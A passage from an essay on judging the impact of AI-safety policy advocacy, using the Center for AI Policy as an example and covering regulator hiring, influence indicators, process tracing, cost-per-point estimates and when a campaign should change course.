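Evidence from other industries is mixed on how the prospect of an industry job affects regulators. Von Knebel cites studies in which companies preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average, perhaps because they took toughness as a sign of expertise. That would give ambitious officials a reason to be strict. Other research found that commissioners who later took industry jobs became more supportive of the industry in their final year in office.

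Both findings can be true. A distant prospect of a job may encourage an official to become competent, while a specific offer gives her a reason to please one company. A long ban on joining the industry would remove that reason but discourage many specialists from entering government. A less restrictive rule would require an official to disclose job talks with a developer as soon as they begin and hand all her work on that company to someone else.

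A different drawback of borrowing staff for a year is that they take their knowledge with them when they leave, and the regulator may then be more dependent on the industry than before. The loan is more useful if the borrowed experts train permanent staff and leave behind tests that those staff can run without them.

### What counts as influence

Counterfactual influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the effort. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so campaigners use indicators they can count.

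| Indicator | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings held | The group has access | Aides are polite to people they will ignore |
| Edits accepted | An office changed its text after getting advice | The bill may die, or others may have asked for the same edit |
| Endorsements cited | A sponsor thinks the group's name is useful | Popular bills attract both endorsements and votes |
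| Votes changed | A legislator switched sides | Party leaders, donors or voters may have persuaded her |
| Conduct changed | A company does something differently | The company may have planned to do it anyway |

A group knows that it caused its own meetings, but its aim is for companies to act more safely. Many other people are usually pressing for that too, so a group can't easily tell how much it contributed. CAIP admitted that it didn't know its own impact. It could show that it had access and that edits it proposed were accepted, and three legislators quoted it in press releases about bills they sponsored. None of this shows whether any company became more careful.

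A law that nobody enforces, like an accepted edit to a draft, shows only that somebody changed a text, yet funders often treat a new law as the final result. An evaluator should go back a year later and check what companies now do that they didn't do before, and whether they also do it in places without the law.

### Tracing who decided what, and when

Process tracing is a way of testing a claimed cause in a single case. The investigator lists the steps by which the campaign supposedly had its effect, works out what evidence each step should have left, and looks for it in drafts, emails, diaries and interviews. She does the same for rival explanations.

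Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) distinguishes several ways to test a claim. A claim that fails a "hoop test" is almost certainly false, but passing does little to support it. "Smoking gun" evidence strongly supports a claim, but its absence doesn't refute the claim.

CAIP endorsed Congressman Tom Kean Jr. after he pledged to prioritise AI safety. He later wrote to the heads of AI companies with pointed questions about their voluntary security commitments, in language that resembled CAIP's survey of candidates. The claim that the survey influenced his letter passes one hoop test (a condition that must hold if the claim is true), because the survey came first. An email in which an aide pasted the survey's wording into a draft would be a smoking gun. A plausible rival explanation is that Kean and CAIP both borrowed phrases from the commitments.

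The resemblance is still some evidence of influence. Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the survey influenced the letter. She would expect such a resemblance 60 per cent of the time if it did and 15 per cent of the time if it didn't. The two possibilities are then equally likely (0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12), so her estimate should rise to 50 per cent. If she finds the same phrases in another group's leaflet, her estimate should fall again.

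Investigators rarely have a document as clear as Anthropic's letter on SB 1047, so they need interviews. An aide who wants to stay friendly will tell a campaigner her memo was very helpful, but people who opposed the bill or have since left the office have less reason to flatter her. She can make the later investigation easier by noting after each meeting what the official already intended to do.

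A campaign that briefs many legislators can also run an experiment by choosing at random whom to brief first and comparing the two groups before briefing the rest. This can reliably detect only large effects. If briefings raised the share of members who co-sponsor a bill from 10 to 25 per cent, about 100 members in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a rise from 10 to 15 per cent would take about 680 in each group, more than the 535 voting members of Congress. Members also talk to each other, so the briefings would partly influence the comparison group.

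### What a $2 million campaign buys

Suppose a campaign costs $2 million and raises a bill's chance of passing from 20 to 25 per cent. If donors think the law would be worth $100 million to the public, the extra 5 percentage points are worth $5 million, and the campaign is a good use of money even though the bill will probably fail.

The 5 points are the weak part of this calculation. Nobody can look up a bill's chance of passing with and without a campaign, so the figure comes from the judgement of people who often work for the campaign. They may honestly believe there was a one in five chance that the campaign put legislators off and lowered the bill's chance of passing by 5 points, a three in ten chance that it did nothing, and an even chance that it added 12 points. The average is −1 + 0 + 6 = 5. The price of $400,000 a point is therefore an average for a campaign that had only an even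 chance of doing any good.

The vote itself is weak evidence of whether a campaign mattered. A donor might think it equally likely that the campaign raised its bill's chance of passing from 20 to 25 per cent and that it left the chance at 20. These chances are so close that she should raise her belief that the campaign helped only from 50 to about 56 per cent if the bill passes, and lower it to about 48 per cent if the bill fails. Celebrating a campaign because its bill passed, or closing it because the bill failed, gives far too much weight to one vote.

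Dividing the credit among several groups is harder still. Suppose ten groups together raise a bill's chance of passing from 20 to 70 per cent. If losing any one group would have made the coalition collapse, each can truthfully claim the full 50 points, and the ten claims add up to an impossible 500. If any nine groups would have done just as well, each group made no difference on its own, although together they added 50 points.

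A donor reviewing the whole coalition should count the 50 points once and divide the full $20 million by them, which again gives $400,000 a point. If the ten groups contributed equally, each one's fair share is 5 points. A donor deciding whether to fund an eleventh group should instead estimate how many points that group would add to what the ten are already doing, which could be close to zero even if the coalition has been very successful.

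Enforcement also affects the cost of each percentage point a campaign gains. If the law has only an even chance of being enforced, the original $2 million campaign raised the chance of an enforced law by 2.5 points, at $800,000 per point. Suppose the bill has passed, and spending another $2 million to win the regulator a proper budget would raise the chance of enforcement from 50 to 60 per cent. Each of those 10 points would cost $200,000. These figures are invented, but budget campaigns win few headlines, so donors may well overlook cheap ones.

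### When to change course

A group should decide what would count as failure before it starts, because people who have worked on something for two years can nearly always find a reason to continue. Several signs should prompt a review:

- Offices agree to a first meeting, but nobody asks for a second or does anything afterwards.
- The list of supporters grows while the people who make the decision, such as ministers or a committee chair, remain as far away as ever.
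- Each new draft loses a clause that the group once called essential, and the group still reports progress.
- Opponents quote the campaign's own material to win votes.
- Staff can't name a decision in the next year that their work might affect.
- The law has passed, but the regulator has asked no questions and companies have changed only their paperwork.

None of these proves the aim is wrong. A group that gets plenty of meetings but no action may need to make a more specific request, and one whose material helps its opponents may need a different messenger. If a second approach fails in the same way, the money would probably achieve more elsewhere.

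Some advocates object that demands for measurable results deprive slow work of funding. Relationships with officials can take years to become useful, and a paper may go unread until a crisis. If a group prepares for an accident that has a 10 per cent chance of happening each year, there is a 73 per cent chance (0.9³) that none will happen in three years. A funder that wants a victory within that time will usually close the group before an accident has tested its work. CAIP closed before any accident of the kind it had prepared for.

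The opposing worry is that work nobody measures can continue for a decade without any effect. Three years without visible results could mean that a group is well prepared or that it is useless. A group that always says its opportunity is still to come can't be proved wrong, and its staff have a strong incentive to believe it.

Funders can test whether a group is prepared without waiting for an accident. They could ask an independent researcher to interview aides about whom they would call if an AI system attacked a hospital, or run an exercise in which officials have a day to respond to an imaginary incident. Aides should name a prepared group among the first they would call, and the group should have a usable draft ready by the evening. A funder might promise three years of funding on the condition that the group passes such a test after eighteen months. General research is harder to test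 this way, but its funder can still ask whether anyone has used it to write a bill, design an evaluation or abandon a bad idea.
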